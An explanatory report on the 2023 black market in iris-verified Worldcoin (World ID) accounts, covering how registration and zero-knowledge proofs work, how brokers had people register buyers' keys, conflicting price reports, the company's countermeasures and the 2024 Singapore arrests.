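# The black market in iris-verified Worldcoin accounts, 2023

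## How could an account tied to someone's eyes be sold?

Worldcoin, renamed World in 2024, is a cryptocurrency and identity project that issues an account, called a World ID, to people who let a machine scan their irises. A World ID is meant to show that its holder is a human being with no other account in the system. In May 2023 news outlets reported a black market in which people in Cambodia, Kenya and other countries went through the scan for a small payment and buyers in China ended up with the World IDs.

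An account could be sold because the owner's eyes matter only at registration. After that, control of the account depends on a secret number on a phone, and in May 2023 Worldcoin had no reliable way to check that the phone belonged to the person whose eyes were scanned.

### Worldcoin in May 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Alex Blania co-founded and led Tools for Humanity, the company behind Worldcoin, according to CoinDesk's *Black Market for Worldcoin Credentials Pops Up in China* (2023). The company makes the Orb, a chrome sphere that scans irises, and World App, the phone app that holds the account. Altman had been involved since 2019, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Founder's Worldcoin Reportedly Perpetuates Black Market for Iris Data*.

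Worldcoin explained its reasoning in a March 2023 post, *Humanness in the Age of AI*. Language models had become so good at imitating people that a written exchange no longer showed who was human, and faked video was making video less reliable as a check. Worldcoin concluded that someone would have to verify in person that users were human. It also argued that if AI created great wealth, a universal basic income could distribute it, but only if nobody could collect twice. As a first step, verified users in eligible countries would get a token called WLD for free.

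In May the token did not exist yet, so early users had only a promise of it. Trading began on 24 July, as Molly White explains in Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* (2023). More than 1.7 million people had signed up anyway, most of them in the Global South, according to The Block's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023). Worldcoin did not operate in mainland China, and CoinDesk found that World App was not available there either. Anyone there who expected the token to be worth something had no legitimate way to sign up for it.

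### One key for each person

Proof-of-personhood schemes such as Worldcoin are meant to show that an account belongs to a real human who has no other account in the system, ideally without revealing who that person is. The usual purpose is to stop one person from using a thousand accounts to cast a thousand votes or collect a thousand shares of a handout. Puzzles that only humans can solve do not help much, because one person can solve a thousand of them.

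In *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, defines such a system more mechanically, as a list of public keys with a guarantee that a different human controls each one. A human can add one key to the list, and a bot can't add any. Each public key is paired with a secret key, which is a long random number. A phone can calculate the public key from the secret key, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the public key to the secret one. The public key is therefore safe to publish, and whoever has the secret key can prove that they control the public key.

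Worldcoin's white paper of 2023, which WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol* reproduces, describes how a key gets there:

1. The user installs World App. The first time it runs, the app generates a pair of keys, and the secret key stays on the phone unless the user chooses to back it up.
2. The user visits an Orb in person and holds up a QR code from the app. The code carries the public key.
3. The Orb checks that a live human is present, photographs both irises and converts the pictures into a string of numbers, the iris code.
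4. The Orb signs a message that joins the iris code to the public key and sends it to a server, which compares the new iris code with every earlier one.
5. If the iris code is new, the server stores it for future comparisons and passes the public key on to a public list on a blockchain. The user now has a World ID.

The comparison in step 4 has to tolerate small differences, since no two photographs of an eye are identical. The server counts the positions at which two iris codes differ, called the Hamming distance. The toy codes 10110100 and 10010100 differ in one place out of eight, which would suggest they came from the same iris. Codes from different people differ in far more places, so the server accepts a newcomer only if the distance to every stored code is large enough.

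The cryptographer Matthew Green reviewed Worldcoin's documentation and part of its code that summer, and noted in *Some rough impressions of Worldcoin* (2023) that none of the key material comes from the iris scan. The phone makes the keys before the user visits an Orb. The iris code is used only to check whether someone can be admitted, and isn't needed when the holder later uses the account. The black market turned out to depend on this separation between the keys and the scan.

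### Proving membership without showing which member

To use a World ID, a person proves, roughly, that they hold the secret key to one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which one. Worldcoin does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If people simply pointed to their own public key and proved they controlled it, every app would receive the same key, and anyone could piece together what its owner did across all of them.

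Let *s* be the secret key and *H* a hash function, a calculation that is easy to run but infeasible to reverse. The public key is *P* = *H*(*s*). An app that requests proof supplies a label *c* for the occasion, such as a particular vote or a particular month's token claim. The phone calculates a one-time code *N* = *H*(*s*, *c*), which cryptographers call a nullifier. It then produces a single proof that it has an *s* whose hash is *P*, that *P* is on the list, and that *N* comes from that same *s* and from *c*. The proof is a short piece of data that a phone cannot feasibly produce unless all three facts hold. The app receives only *N* and the proof, which it can check without *s* or *P*.

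If someone uses the same key twice in the same vote, it produces the same *N* both times, and the app rejects the second request. A different vote or app gives a different *N*, and nobody without the secret key can match the two. The app's operator learns only that the request came from one of the 1.7 million keys on the list. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, still describes World's proofs this way and cites the project's own count of about 18 million verified people.

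### The Orb checks the eyes and takes the phone on trust

Steps 2 and 3 of the registration happen side by side, and nothing links them. The Orb checks that a living person with unregistered irises is standing in front of it, but not whose phone made the QR code. A public key does not identify its owner, and according to the white paper, the designers deliberately kept the Orb "air-gapped" from the phone so that it would learn nothing about the user's handset or network. This protects the user's privacy, but it also means the Orb would accept a code from a phone on another continent.

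In July 2023, Buterin described how a person can take money to register somebody else's public key instead of their own, which gives the other person control of the ID.

An invented example shows how simple a sale could be. Achieng lives in Nairobi and has never registered. Lin lives in Shenzhen and has World App on a phone, perhaps bought through the shopping site Taobao, where CoinDesk found sellers offering the download on its own. Lin's app generates a pair of keys and displays a QR code, and Lin sends a picture of the code to Mutua, a broker. Mutua offers Achieng a few dollars, walks with her to the Orb and gives her a phone showing Lin's code.

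The Orb reads Lin's public key. Achieng passes the first check because she is alive and human, and the Orb signs a message that joins her iris code to Lin's key. Achieng has never enrolled, so the server finds no earlier match for her iris code and adds Lin's key to the list. Lin's phone in Shenzhen now holds the only copy of the secret key to a valid World ID, and Achieng goes home with the cash. If she later returns with her own phone, the server will recognise her irises and reject her as a duplicate, unless Worldcoin gives her a way to cancel the old ID and start again.

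Every check worked correctly, confirming that the person scanned was a unique human and that only one key was registered with her eyes. The mistake was assuming that the key belonged to her.

Something close to this arrangement seems to have existed. The Golden Finance reporter Jessy interviewed a broker, named only as Allen, who said he ran teams in Kenya that took hired workers to Orb sites to be scanned for customers in China. According to Allen, staff at the sites noticed the same people bringing in group after group, and his teams tipped them to let it continue. This is one man's account of his own business, and nobody has corroborated it in detail, but it fits the mechanism.

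Worldcoin had anticipated the general problem. Its March post describes proof of personhood as one layer and authentication as a second layer above it, which ensures that only the legitimate owner of an identity can use it. The white paper, in the chapter that WorldDAO's *World ID* reproduces, also distinguishes showing that you have the keys from showing that you are the person who received the ID, and treats the second as important for preventing sales. It proposed two ways to test this, a selfie that the phone would compare with a face image from the Orb, and a return visit to an Orb. In May 2023, proof of personhood was running, but neither of these tests was in operation.

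Key substitution undercuts one of the project's own estimates. According to the March post, a person who wanted 1,000 bot accounts would have to find 1,000 humans willing to vouch for them consistently. With key substitution, that person would still need 1,000 humans, but each would have to turn up only once.

### Irises, registrations and accounts

Much of the coverage described the goods as irises. BlockBeats, the Chinese crypto outlet that broke the story, wrote of users "buying «iris»" in a post that ForkLog reproduced in *Worldcoin to bolster security to tackle the biometric black market*. Gizmodo put "iris data" in its headline, although its article also included the company's reply that World IDs, not iris scans, were being transferred. The same confusion appeared in an academic survey of online identity systems, *SoK: The Ghost Trilemma* (2023), which repeated that biometric data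 was reportedly on sale in bulk.

A picture of an iris would have been of little use to these buyers. Tools for Humanity fitted the Orb with cameras and lighting across several parts of the spectrum so that it could tell a living eye from a fake. No such defence is perfect, but fooling it would have been far harder than paying someone to stand in front of it. A picture also can't unlock an existing account, because the secret key does not come from the eye. As Buterin notes, someone with a good scan could check the database to see whether that person has signed up. The scan might also reveal more about them, but neither use would give a buyer a World ID. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* noted at the time that BlockBeats had not said whether the supposed scans were genuine or had ever worked.

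Lin bought a registration, which matches the company's own description. Worldcoin told The Block that people had received incentives to sign up, and that the resulting World IDs had gone to someone else's copy of World App. By this description, the seller never has the secret key.

A person can also register honestly and sell the account afterwards by handing over the phone or the keys. Green noted in an aside that this is possible because using a World ID after the scan relies only on the keys in the wallet. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* described people in Cambodia and Kenya signing up and then selling their World IDs and tokens for cash.

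Buying a new registration is safer than buying an existing account, because anyone who once had the account's secret key on a phone may have kept a copy, for example in a cloud backup, and could keep using the account. Lin does not face that risk, because the key was never in Nairobi. That May, Worldcoin introduced a QR code that keeps changing, which makes it harder to forward a picture of the code but does not prevent the sale of accounts that are already verified. A broker could also combine the two methods by registering workers' eyes to the broker's own phones and selling the accounts later. Allen described the team reselling accounts to users in China, which is compatible with either method.

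### Why a sold World ID looks like any other

Suppose Lin now uses the World ID to join an online forum that admits one account per person. The forum receives a valid proof and a nullifier that has not been used there before, just as it would have if Achieng had joined. The registered key has been Lin's from the start, so there is no change of owner to detect. If Achieng had registered her own key and sold it a month later, the proofs still would not reveal the sale. The same key gives the same nullifier, so the new owner would appear to be the old member coming back.

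Bulk buying is equally hard to detect. If Lin bought fifty World IDs, they would produce fifty different nullifiers, and the forum would count fifty people. A bank might check how a customer behaves elsewhere, but World ID is designed to withhold that information. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) includes this privacy in its definition of a good system, which requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that nobody be able to trace or link the holder's activity across services, even if the services and the issuer pool their records. A system that protects privacy this well leaves very little evidence when someone gets around the one-credential limit by buying other people's credentials.

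Some traces remain outside the proof, such as the network addresses that a forum can see. To build a proof, World App normally requests the position of its key on the list from a server, whose operator can then connect the key to a network address. The white paper calls this a minor breach of privacy. In principle, Tools for Humanity could have looked for keys that entered the system at an Orb in Nairobi and then made all their requests from Shenzhen. But an anonymising network would hide this pattern, and an honest user who had moved abroad would also produce it.

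Worldcoin said it discovered the trade through "threat and awareness monitoring" but did not explain what that involved. Allen, however, said the trade was easy to spot from signup totals, which regional managers could see. An ordinary Orb site in Kenya signed up about ten people a day, he said, while his teams were bringing around a hundred.

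## What did the reports of May 2023 establish?

Worldcoin confirmed on the day the story broke that the trade was real, but its size is much less certain. Most of the published details about sellers and prices came from one Chinese outlet's posts and from online advertisements, and the only count of sold accounts came from the company that had issued them.

### How the story spread

BlockBeats first reported the trade on 18 May 2023 in a Twitter thread. It wrote in the opening post, which ForkLog embedded in an article the next day, that Worldcoin was "going viral" in mainland China even though people could not register there. Crypto users got around this by buying irises from a Cambodian village and from Africa for "$30 or cheaper". Middlemen had villagers scanned in large numbers and sold the results, according to the thread summary in Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin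 project incentivizes a black market for biometric data*. BlockBeats called this "eyeball speculation".

Biometric Update, which also relied on BlockBeats' reporting, described the Cambodian sellers as "KYC merchants". Such merchants sell accounts or credentials that have already passed a "know your customer" check, which banks and crypto exchanges use to verify the identity of new clients. CoinDesk noted that black markets of this kind already existed in China for crypto exchanges and other apps, so the same sellers could plausibly have added Worldcoin accounts. However, BlockBeats had not shown that any of the accounts worked.

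The Block reported the story the same day, crediting BlockBeats for the price, the source countries and the description of the buyers. It added a written statement from a Worldcoin spokesperson, who confirmed that World IDs had gone to third parties and said the problem was confined to "a few hundred instances". This admission is the best evidence from that month, because the company could see its own registration records and had good reason to deny the story if it could.

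Gizmodo also relied on BlockBeats for its account of the trade. The company gave Gizmodo the same figure by email and insisted that people were selling World IDs, not iris scans. The article also mentioned a separate incident in which hackers put malware on several Orb operators' devices and got into the portal where operators see their sign-ups and earnings. A spokesperson said the hackers had taken no biometric or other sensitive data.

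CoinDesk's report of 24 May added some first-hand observation of the Chinese market, drawn from Taobao listings and search figures. On Weibo, a Chinese counterpart to Twitter, searches for the Worldcoin hashtag rose from zero earlier in May to a peak of almost 20,000 on 21 May. On the messaging app WeChat, searches peaked on 18 May, up 225 per cent on the day before. CoinDesk suggested that Altman's testimony to the US Congress on 16 May could have increased interest. News of the black market may also have contributed, since the WeChat peak fell on the day of BlockBeats' posts and the Weibo peak came three days later. The search figures measure interest in Worldcoin, not purchases. CoinDesk cited social media posts for the claim that the accounts often came from countries like Cambodia and Kenya.

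### Conflicting prices

The published prices disagree, partly because they refer to different things, and retelling added to the confusion. In August, Nieva (2023) described the goods as leaked hashes of iris scans (iris codes) in *山姆·奥特曼与世界币的真相和谎言*, the Chinese version of a Forbes investigation.

| Amount | What it was for | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $30 or less | An "iris" from Cambodia or Africa | BlockBeats' post, in ForkLog |
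| $20 | The reward a buyer would collect | The same post |
| As little as $20 | A fake iris scan | CoinDesk, citing BlockBeats |
| As little as $20 | A leaked iris code | Nieva |
| RMB 9.9 ($1.41) | A download of World App | Taobao listing seen by CoinDesk |
| RMB 499 (about $71) | Full verification | Taobao listing seen by CoinDesk |

CoinDesk probably mistook the reward for the price, unless BlockBeats gave a second figure elsewhere in its thread. Nieva, who reported the $20 price only as hearsay, may have repeated the mistake.

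Nieva's description of what was sold is also doubtful. He mentioned the leaked iris codes right after the theft of operators' logins, which could lead a reader to think that hackers had stolen the codes and put them up for sale. The company told CoinDesk that no sensitive data had been shared. That claim fits how the system worked, because a buyer needed a registered key, not an iris code.

The gap between $30 and $71 could be a retailer's markup, or it could mean very little, since sellers can ask any price on Taobao. CoinDesk did not report buying a verification, so the RMB 499 listings may have led to working accounts, accounts that Worldcoin later cancelled, or nothing. The company's statement shows that some World IDs reached third parties but does not connect them to these sellers.

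### A few hundred instances

If "a few hundred" means 300 to 900, Worldcoin had found problems with roughly 0.02 to 0.05 per cent of its 1.7 million sign-ups, or at most about one in 1,900.

That percentage covers only the cases the company noticed. Since a sold World ID looks like any other, a careful broker's customers would not appear in the count. If Worldcoin caught one sale in ten, the true total would have been 3,000 to 9,000 accounts, still at most about half of one per cent of sign-ups. At the pace the broker Allen described, about a hundred people a day, his teams in Kenya alone would have reached the company's count of 300 to 900 in three to nine days.

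The count could also include some innocent people, since the spokesperson called the activity "suspicious and potentially fraudulent". For example, someone might have signed up on a family member's phone. A few hundred is still a reasonable minimum, because the company had little reason to exaggerate and the method of sale was hard to detect. But Worldcoin did not publish the cases, so nobody outside the company could check them.

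The global percentage may also hide local concentrations of sales. Brokers would have worked where they could find an Orb and people willing to take a small payment. A few hundred sales are a tiny share of 1.7 million sign-ups, but they could have been a large share of one month's registrations at one site. Worldcoin gave no breakdown by country or date.

### What buyers stood to gain

By BlockBeats' figures, someone who paid the full $30 for a $20 reward would lose $10, so the purchase made sense only at a lower price or as a bet that the reward would grow. Even the $20 was notional, because WLD was not yet trading. BuzzFeed News reported in April 2022 that Worldcoin had at first offered newcomers $20 worth of future tokens, then switched in late 2021 to a fixed 25 WLD, whatever they turned out to be worth. The $20 figure may come from that original offer.

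A buyer who paid $30 for an account with 25 WLD to collect would break even at $1.20 per token. After trading began in July, Biometric Update, citing Reuters, valued the 25 tokens at about $50, or $2 each. TechCabal's *Kenyans are scanning their irises in exchange for Worldcoin tokens* (2023) gave a similar value of 7,700 Kenyan shillings. The $30 buyer would have made about $20. A Taobao customer who paid RMB 499 needed about $2.84 per token to break even and would have lost about $21. Worldcoin had also offered a smaller incentive in mid-May, when it announced that people who signed up would get free NFTs (digital collectibles) through a partnership with the email service Dmail.

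These sums assume that a bought account could claim the tokens, which the May reports could not confirm because there were no tokens to claim yet. Technically, the buyer should have been able to claim them, because the buyer's phone held the secret key. But Worldcoin did not offer the token in China, so it could have refused claims from there or cancelled the accounts it had flagged. A buyer in May therefore risked losing money if the token's price was low or if Worldcoin noticed the sale.

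### Why brokers found willing operators

Brokers earned the difference between what the customer paid them and what they paid the person at the Orb. The May reports do not give the split, so $30 should not be read as the seller's share.

The Orb operators, local contractors who ran the scanning sites, also had reasons to welcome a broker who brought a crowd. According to BuzzFeed News, Worldcoin normally paid them $3 per sign-up and $6 for each one beyond their target, typically around 500 a week. Operators had to give up the Orb if they fell short of 500 two weeks in a row, and could get another if they passed 700 two weeks in a row.

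In March 2022 Worldcoin changed its terms in some markets. Users there could claim their 25 tokens in ten weekly portions, and the operator earned $5.30 if the user claimed at least three times and $0.60 otherwise. The change was presumably meant to reward operators for finding people who would use the app, but it could also have rewarded them for helping a broker. A buyer who had paid for the tokens would come back every week, while a villager with no interest in crypto might never open the app again. Worldcoin warned at the time that its pay model might change again, so these terms may not have applied in May 2023.

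Some operators cheated for their bonuses. Two told BuzzFeed News that they could sign people up more than once, and one described scanning about 20 friends repeatedly in one night. Nieva later reported that the company had discovered a flaw in late 2022 that let operators register the same person several times. They waited until a scan was almost over and then put a different person in front of the Orb. At least three operators in Kenya lost their jobs over it, and one user said a colleague had made about 100 registrations this way.

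Worldcoin fixed the flaw in early 2023, and Nieva did not report that anyone had sold the extra accounts. But they would have suited a broker well, and a buyer could not have told them apart from accounts that belonged to real people. Some of the World IDs on sale that spring could have come from this flaw rather than from villagers selling their own accounts.

### What the sellers knew

The Block, Gizmodo and CoinDesk did not quote anyone who had sold an account. The best guide to what a seller might have known is 2022 reporting on how Worldcoin recruited its first users, though those users signed up for themselves.

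Kudzanayi, a 32-year-old truck driver who needed money, noticed a small crowd in a shopping mall around three men with an Orb. They promised a free T-shirt and a $20 Worldcoin voucher to anyone who agreed to a scan, and one of them boasted that the voucher would rise in value by 500 per cent. When BuzzFeed News texted him months later, it was still worth nothing. He took the reporter for a company representative and replied, "You are thieves." Eileen Guo and Adi Renaldi of *MIT Technology Review* found recruiters visiting villages in West Java, Indonesia, for a day or two at a time. Pixel Envy's *Worldcoin’s First Half-Million Test Users Are Treated More Like Unconsenting Subjects* quotes their description of inducements that ranged from cash to AirPods, and of very little information about what the project intended.

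Critics called this exploitation. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, told BuzzFeed News that the company was taking advantage of "vulnerable people" by concentrating on poorer countries. Peter Howson, a researcher at Northumbria University, told Context's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin collects biometrics in Mexico* that Worldcoin had collected much of its data without informed consent. Nick Almond and Andrew Bailey, in Blockworks' *Worldcoin isn’t as bad as it sounds*, linked the recruitment to the black market, arguing that Worldcoin had sought out the people who would accept the least for a scan and should have expected someone else to offer to buy their accounts.

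Worldcoin replied that it had tested the Orb in countries meant to represent the whole world, and its tests did include Germany and Norway as well as Kenya and Indonesia. Blania conceded that communication and marketing "could have been clearer and better" in some places. The consent forms were in English, but the company said that operators explained them in local languages. This is a weak answer, because the operators earned money from each sign-up. One operator recalled a company representative advising, "Just tell people it's free money," although Worldcoin's written guidelines forbade operators to describe the token as a great investment.

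Selling may still have been a sensible choice for someone who understood the deal. Worldcoin had repeatedly postponed the token, and its contract with operators did not promise that the token would ever exist. A few dollars right away could easily look better than 25 tokens that might never be issued. But the seller gave up the chance to collect about $50 two months later and might not be able to register again. Brokers had good reason not to explain this, and the May reports do not show whether anyone did.

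### Blania's denial

Blania discussed the black market that August in a podcast interview, Unchained's *Orb Outrage* (2023), and said that the launch of the token had changed the bargain. Unchained summarised the allegation as people selling their biometric data so that others could claim the free tokens, and quoted his response: "This is not what's happening here." He probably meant that nobody was selling iris scans, because he went on to say that users could technically sell their credentials and that nothing fundamentally prevented it. A denial of any trade would also have contradicted the company's own statement in May.

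He argued that people now had less reason to sell because they could make more by keeping the tokens themselves. The argument has some merit. TechCabal found Kenyans queuing in shopping malls to be scanned, and local crypto firms helping them turn their tokens into cash. Someone who could get $50 that way had little reason to accept part of $30.

But a higher token price also raises what a buyer will pay for an account. Nieva saw screenshots from three operators showing that faults in World App had kept some people from claiming their tokens, and one operator in Kenya reported hundreds of complaints. Blania's argument also does not cover a person who claims the tokens and then sells the account.

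### Who was buying

No reporter identified a buyer. BlockBeats called the buyers crypto users, Gizmodo called them fraudsters, and the prices suggest that they hoped to profit from free tokens. CoinDesk noted that a World ID worked only with the company's own wallet app at the time, so someone running a network of bots would have had little immediate use for one.

Almond and Bailey pointed out that anyone with more than $30 could now control more than one digital identity. That follows from the price, but none of the May reports documented a person doing it or a bot using a bought account. The reports could not rule this out either, because the company did not say how many people had received the accounts it found. The few hundred instances could have been as many customers with one extra World ID each, or a handful of speculators with dozens each.

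## What did Worldcoin change, and did the trade stop?

Worldcoin announced two changes to registration on the day the story broke. It later let people cancel a World ID that had ended up on someone else's phone, and then began testing a selfie check so that only the person scanned could use the account. The trade continued after the early measures, and in July 2024 migrant workers in Singapore were still signing up and handing over their accounts for cash. It is less clear whether the trade continued after the selfie check, because the main later evidence is a screenshot from April 2026.

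### Changes at the Orb

The spokesperson who confirmed the sales to The Block in May 2023 mentioned "adjustments to the initial in-person signup process" and a switch from fixed QR codes to changing ones, but did not describe the adjustments. One possible adjustment, asking people to unlock their own phones and open World App, might have caught workers carrying borrowed phones. But operators earned money from each sign-up and, according to the broker Allen, also took tips, so they had little reason to enforce a rule against someone who brought them customers.

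If the code expires quickly, Lin, the invented buyer in Shenzhen, has to be online while Achieng is at the Orb in Nairobi. They might still manage it over a video call. Changing codes also don't prevent the broker, Mutua, from registering Achieng's eyes to a phone that already has World App and selling the account afterwards.

### Letting the seller cancel

Re-verification lets a person return to an Orb, get a new World ID and have the old one cancelled. Worldcoin had considered this before the scandal, writing in March 2023 that a proof of personhood should be "difficult to sell or steal, yet easy to recover". The company expected a second scan to deter sales.

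Vitalik Buterin explains why re-registration might discourage the trade in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* Suppose Achieng sells her account to Lin, then goes back to the Orb with her own phone. Her irises match the earlier registration, but the system cancels Lin's key and accepts hers instead of rejecting her as a duplicate. Lin cannot prevent this, so Achieng's promise to give up the account for good is hard to trust, and Lin should pay less for it or refuse to buy.

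Suppose an account collects $5 in tokens every two weeks, or $130 over a year. A buyer who was certain of keeping it for the year might pay up to $130. If there is a one-in-five chance after each payment that the seller will cancel, the buyer can expect only about five payments, worth $25.

This works much less well when the reward comes all at once. A buyer who can collect $50 on the first day loses little if the seller cancels on the second. The seller can't get the tokens back either, because a reset does not recover the wallet, according to Worldcoin's *Introducing World ID 2.0* (2023). Re-verification therefore protects an account's future use much better than its sign-up bonus, which many buyers in 2023 seemed to want.

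Buterin's two conditions were that sellers must know they can cancel and must be able to reach an Orb. He thought neither would hold in the short term, because most people had never heard of proof of personhood and would hold up a QR code for $30. Regular payments of free tokens could help by giving people a reason to learn about the system and to reclaim an account they had sold. Buterin also suggested having people say a phrase aloud at registration to confirm that they knew they could register again.

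Sellers who wanted to cancel a sold account could have trouble reaching an Orb. By Buterin's count, there were only a few hundred in the world in July 2023. Recruiters stayed in Indonesian villages for only a day or two, so a seller who changed her mind the following week might have had to travel a long way to find one. Regulators could also remove the Orbs. Hong Kong ordered Worldcoin to cease operations in May 2024 over privacy risks, according to The Straits Times' *Seven under Singapore police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts*. Such an order protects people who haven't been scanned, but leaves those who have already sold an account with no local way to cancel it.

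A buyer could also threaten to hurt a seller who cancels, and would find out quickly because the account would stop working. Lin is too far away to frighten Achieng, but Mutua lives in the same city and may know where to find her. Buterin raised the possibility of such threats and thought they would be hard to prevent, especially where users did not understand the system well.

### Evidence from Idena

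Idena, another project, offers some evidence that cancellation can deter sales. It is a blockchain that checks for unique humans by having everyone solve puzzles at the same time. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman studied it from August 2019 to May 2022 in *Compressed to 0*. Idena locked 20 per cent of each account's earnings inside the account, so older accounts had more money at stake. The owner could withdraw this money at any time, but doing so destroyed the account's verified status. A seller therefore had a reason to empty the account straight after the sale, leaving the buyer with nothing.

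The authors concluded that Idena had discouraged account trading. However, Idena also made people pass the puzzles again every one to three weeks, so cancellation may not fully explain the result. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, which is another reason for some caution, although the paper is fairly critical of the project. Once people could no longer trade accounts easily, operators paid them to keep passing the test but controlled their accounts.

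Cancelling was also much easier for Idena's sellers than it is for Achieng. They could do it online and get money for it, while she has to find an Orb and gains the right to collect future tokens, which may be worth less than the bus fare.

### New problems with resetting

A reset gives the user a new secret key and therefore new nullifiers, the codes that otherwise stay the same when a person repeats an action on a service. Worldcoin's developer documentation, *World ID Reset*, warns that the person will look like a new user and can repeat an action meant to be limited to one per human. Worldcoin allows only one reset every 14 days and advises services to ask for a new proof at regular intervals. For example, a social network might require a new proof every 30 days to keep a verified badge. A person who reset could then have two badges for a while but could renew only one.

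The white paper reproduced by WorldDAO has a neater solution for votes, which excludes anyone who reset their World ID after voting began. But a shop that gives each human one welcome gift has no natural period to use. Achieng could sell her World ID to someone who wants the gift, reset it two weeks later and sell the new one. Only one of her World IDs would work at a time, but if she kept doing this, the shop could give away about 26 gifts a year.

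Re-verification also makes a stolen iris image more useful. Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that once an Orb can replace the secret key, an attacker who fools it with a fake eye could cancel the victim's World ID and get a new one. Fooling the Orb would still be difficult.

### When re-verification became available

Worldcoin was discussing recovery by March 2023, but people could not use it yet. The white paper, published that July, put re-issuance "on the roadmap for the next 2-3 months". On 13 December Worldcoin announced it again as part of World ID 2.0. Worldcoin launched app integrations, an app store and a weaker form of verification based on the user's phone that day, and said the rest would follow "gradually in the months ahead". Ohlhaver and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody could use re-issuance as of that December.

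People who sold accounts in May 2023 had no way to cancel them for at least seven months. WLD began trading during that time, so buyers could collect and sell tokens before any seller could cancel an account.

The exact launch date of resets is unclear. The documentation describes them as available but is undated. It uses the name Worldcoin, so it was probably written before the project changed its name to World in 2024.

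In April 2024, Worldcoin added another way to end a World ID by letting holders ask for their iris codes to be deleted. According to The Block's *Worldcoin iris codes can be deleted upon request*, the World ID becomes invalid, and the company erases the code after six months. Worldcoin introduced the wait to prevent fraud. The holder can't verify again during that time, so a seller who wanted a working World ID again would do better with a reset.

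### Face Auth

Re-verification relies on the seller to act, while Face Auth is supposed to stop the buyer even if the seller does nothing. The white paper promised it for 2023, but the pilot started in select locations on 19 September 2024, according to The Block's *Worldcoin testing facial recognition for its World App* (2024). Worldcoin said Face Auth would defend against someone who "steals (or purchases)" a phone and uses the World ID on it, as Haig reported in *Worldcoin Pilots ‘Face Auth’ Account Verification To Prevent Fraud*.

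The Orb photographs the user's face as well as the irises and sends the encrypted picture to the user's phone. When an app requests Face Auth, the user takes a selfie. The phone itself compares the selfie with the Orb's picture, according to a description of the feature in The Manila Times (2024).

A face check is reliable enough for this, although Worldcoin considers it too unreliable for checking whether someone has registered before. If a face check confused two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, Lin would have a tiny chance of passing as Achieng. But if the Orb used the same check to compare a newcomer with 1.7 million registered users, it would find about 17 false matches.

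Face Auth should block both kinds of sale. If Achieng registers Lin's key, the picture of her face presumably goes to Lin's phone, where Lin's selfie won't match it. Lin's selfie also won't match if Achieng registers her own key and later sells Lin the phone.

However, the check only helps in apps that require it. Worldcoin's World ID 2.0 announcement described face authentication as an extra level of security that apps could require, so Lin could still get into a forum that accepted an ordinary World ID. The check also did not cover many accounts created before the change, because the phone needs a copy of the Orb's picture and many early users did not have one.

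A skilled buyer might also tamper with the phone. The white paper says nobody can be certain that a user's phone is running the right code or that its camera feed is real, so it recommends the selfie check only for lower-stakes uses. For more important ones it proposes a return to the Orb, which it compares to visiting a bank or notary. A return visit would be much harder to fake, but few people would make one often. Achieng could also take the selfie herself if Lin paid her each time.

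Worldcoin could also have made every World ID expire after, say, a year. A buyer would then have needed the seller to return for another iris scan to renew it. According to the 2023 white paper, World IDs stayed valid indefinitely unless revoked, and the company had not decided whether to change this.

### The arrests in Singapore

In July 2024, reporters from The Straits Times found people queueing for eye scans in the basement of the GR.iD shopping mall in Singapore. Many were migrant workers who seemed to be taking instructions from "agents". One worker said that each of them received about $45 in cash (probably Singapore dollars, or about US$33) for giving the agents control of a new account and its tokens. BlockBeats reported that buyers in China paid less than that for a whole account in 2023, and brokers took a share of the price. Higher wages in Singapore might explain the difference,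 and so might the tokens having a market price by then.

On 7 August the Singapore police announced that they had arrested four men and a woman aged between 27 and 52. Three of the men had allegedly recruited people to sign up on behalf of third parties, then taken over the accounts and tokens in exchange for cash. They passed some of these to the fourth man and the woman, who police believed were buying and delivering them. Officers seized more than 200 mobile phones, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Men And One Woman Arrested* (2024).

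The police did not say what the phones were for. The recruiters may well have registered workers directly on them, which would have made changing QR codes irrelevant. The 200 phones are not a reliable count of accounts sold, since some phones may have been unused and other accounts may already have gone to customers.

The suspected offence was providing a payment service without a licence, which carries a fine of up to S$125,000, up to three years in prison, or both. Singapore treats trading crypto tokens as a payment service. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong told parliament in a reply on 9 September that Worldcoin itself did not provide such a service, but that people who bought or sold its accounts and tokens as a business might be providing one. By then seven people were under investigation, apparently including the five who had been arrested.

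This law fits dealers who handle accounts that hold tokens. It less clearly covers someone who sold a World ID with no tokens attached, or a worker who sold one account. The police still warned that people who gave away accounts could be liable if someone else used them for crime.

The company told DL News (*Singapore warns against Worldcoin accounts trade*) that the police were not investigating Worldcoin or Tools for Humanity and that the suspects had no affiliation with the project. The police statement does not contradict this. But visiting reporters could see agents directing a queue of workers in a public shopping mall, so the people running the Orb probably could too.

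The case is better documented than the 2023 trade because a seller described the deal and police seized physical evidence, but it still doesn't show how many accounts were sold. The police called their findings preliminary, and the reports from August and September record no charges or convictions.

Singapore also sent migrant workers notices about keeping their personal data safe. The notices could make them more cautious about selling accounts, but those who had already sold one needed to know how to cancel it.

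### Accounts for fifty cents

In April 2026 ZachXBT, a pseudonymous crypto fraud investigator who advises the investment firm Paradigm, wrote that World had created "a black market for verified accounts". According to *Paradigm’s ZachXBT Alleges Sam Altman’s Worldcoin (WLD) of Scam* (Singh, 2026), he posted a screenshot of accounts on sale for as little as $0.50 on escrow platforms, which hold a buyer's money until the seller delivers. *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026) covered the same accusations. Neither article included a reply from World.

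The screenshot is evidence that someone was advertising accounts, but it does not show that anyone bought one or that the accounts worked. The word "verified" is also ambiguous, because World now has several levels of verification, and a seller could truthfully use the word for an account whose owner had never been scanned by an Orb. According to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*, the lowest level requires only a selfie, the next requires an official identity document, and the highest, called "Human", provides the most assurance.

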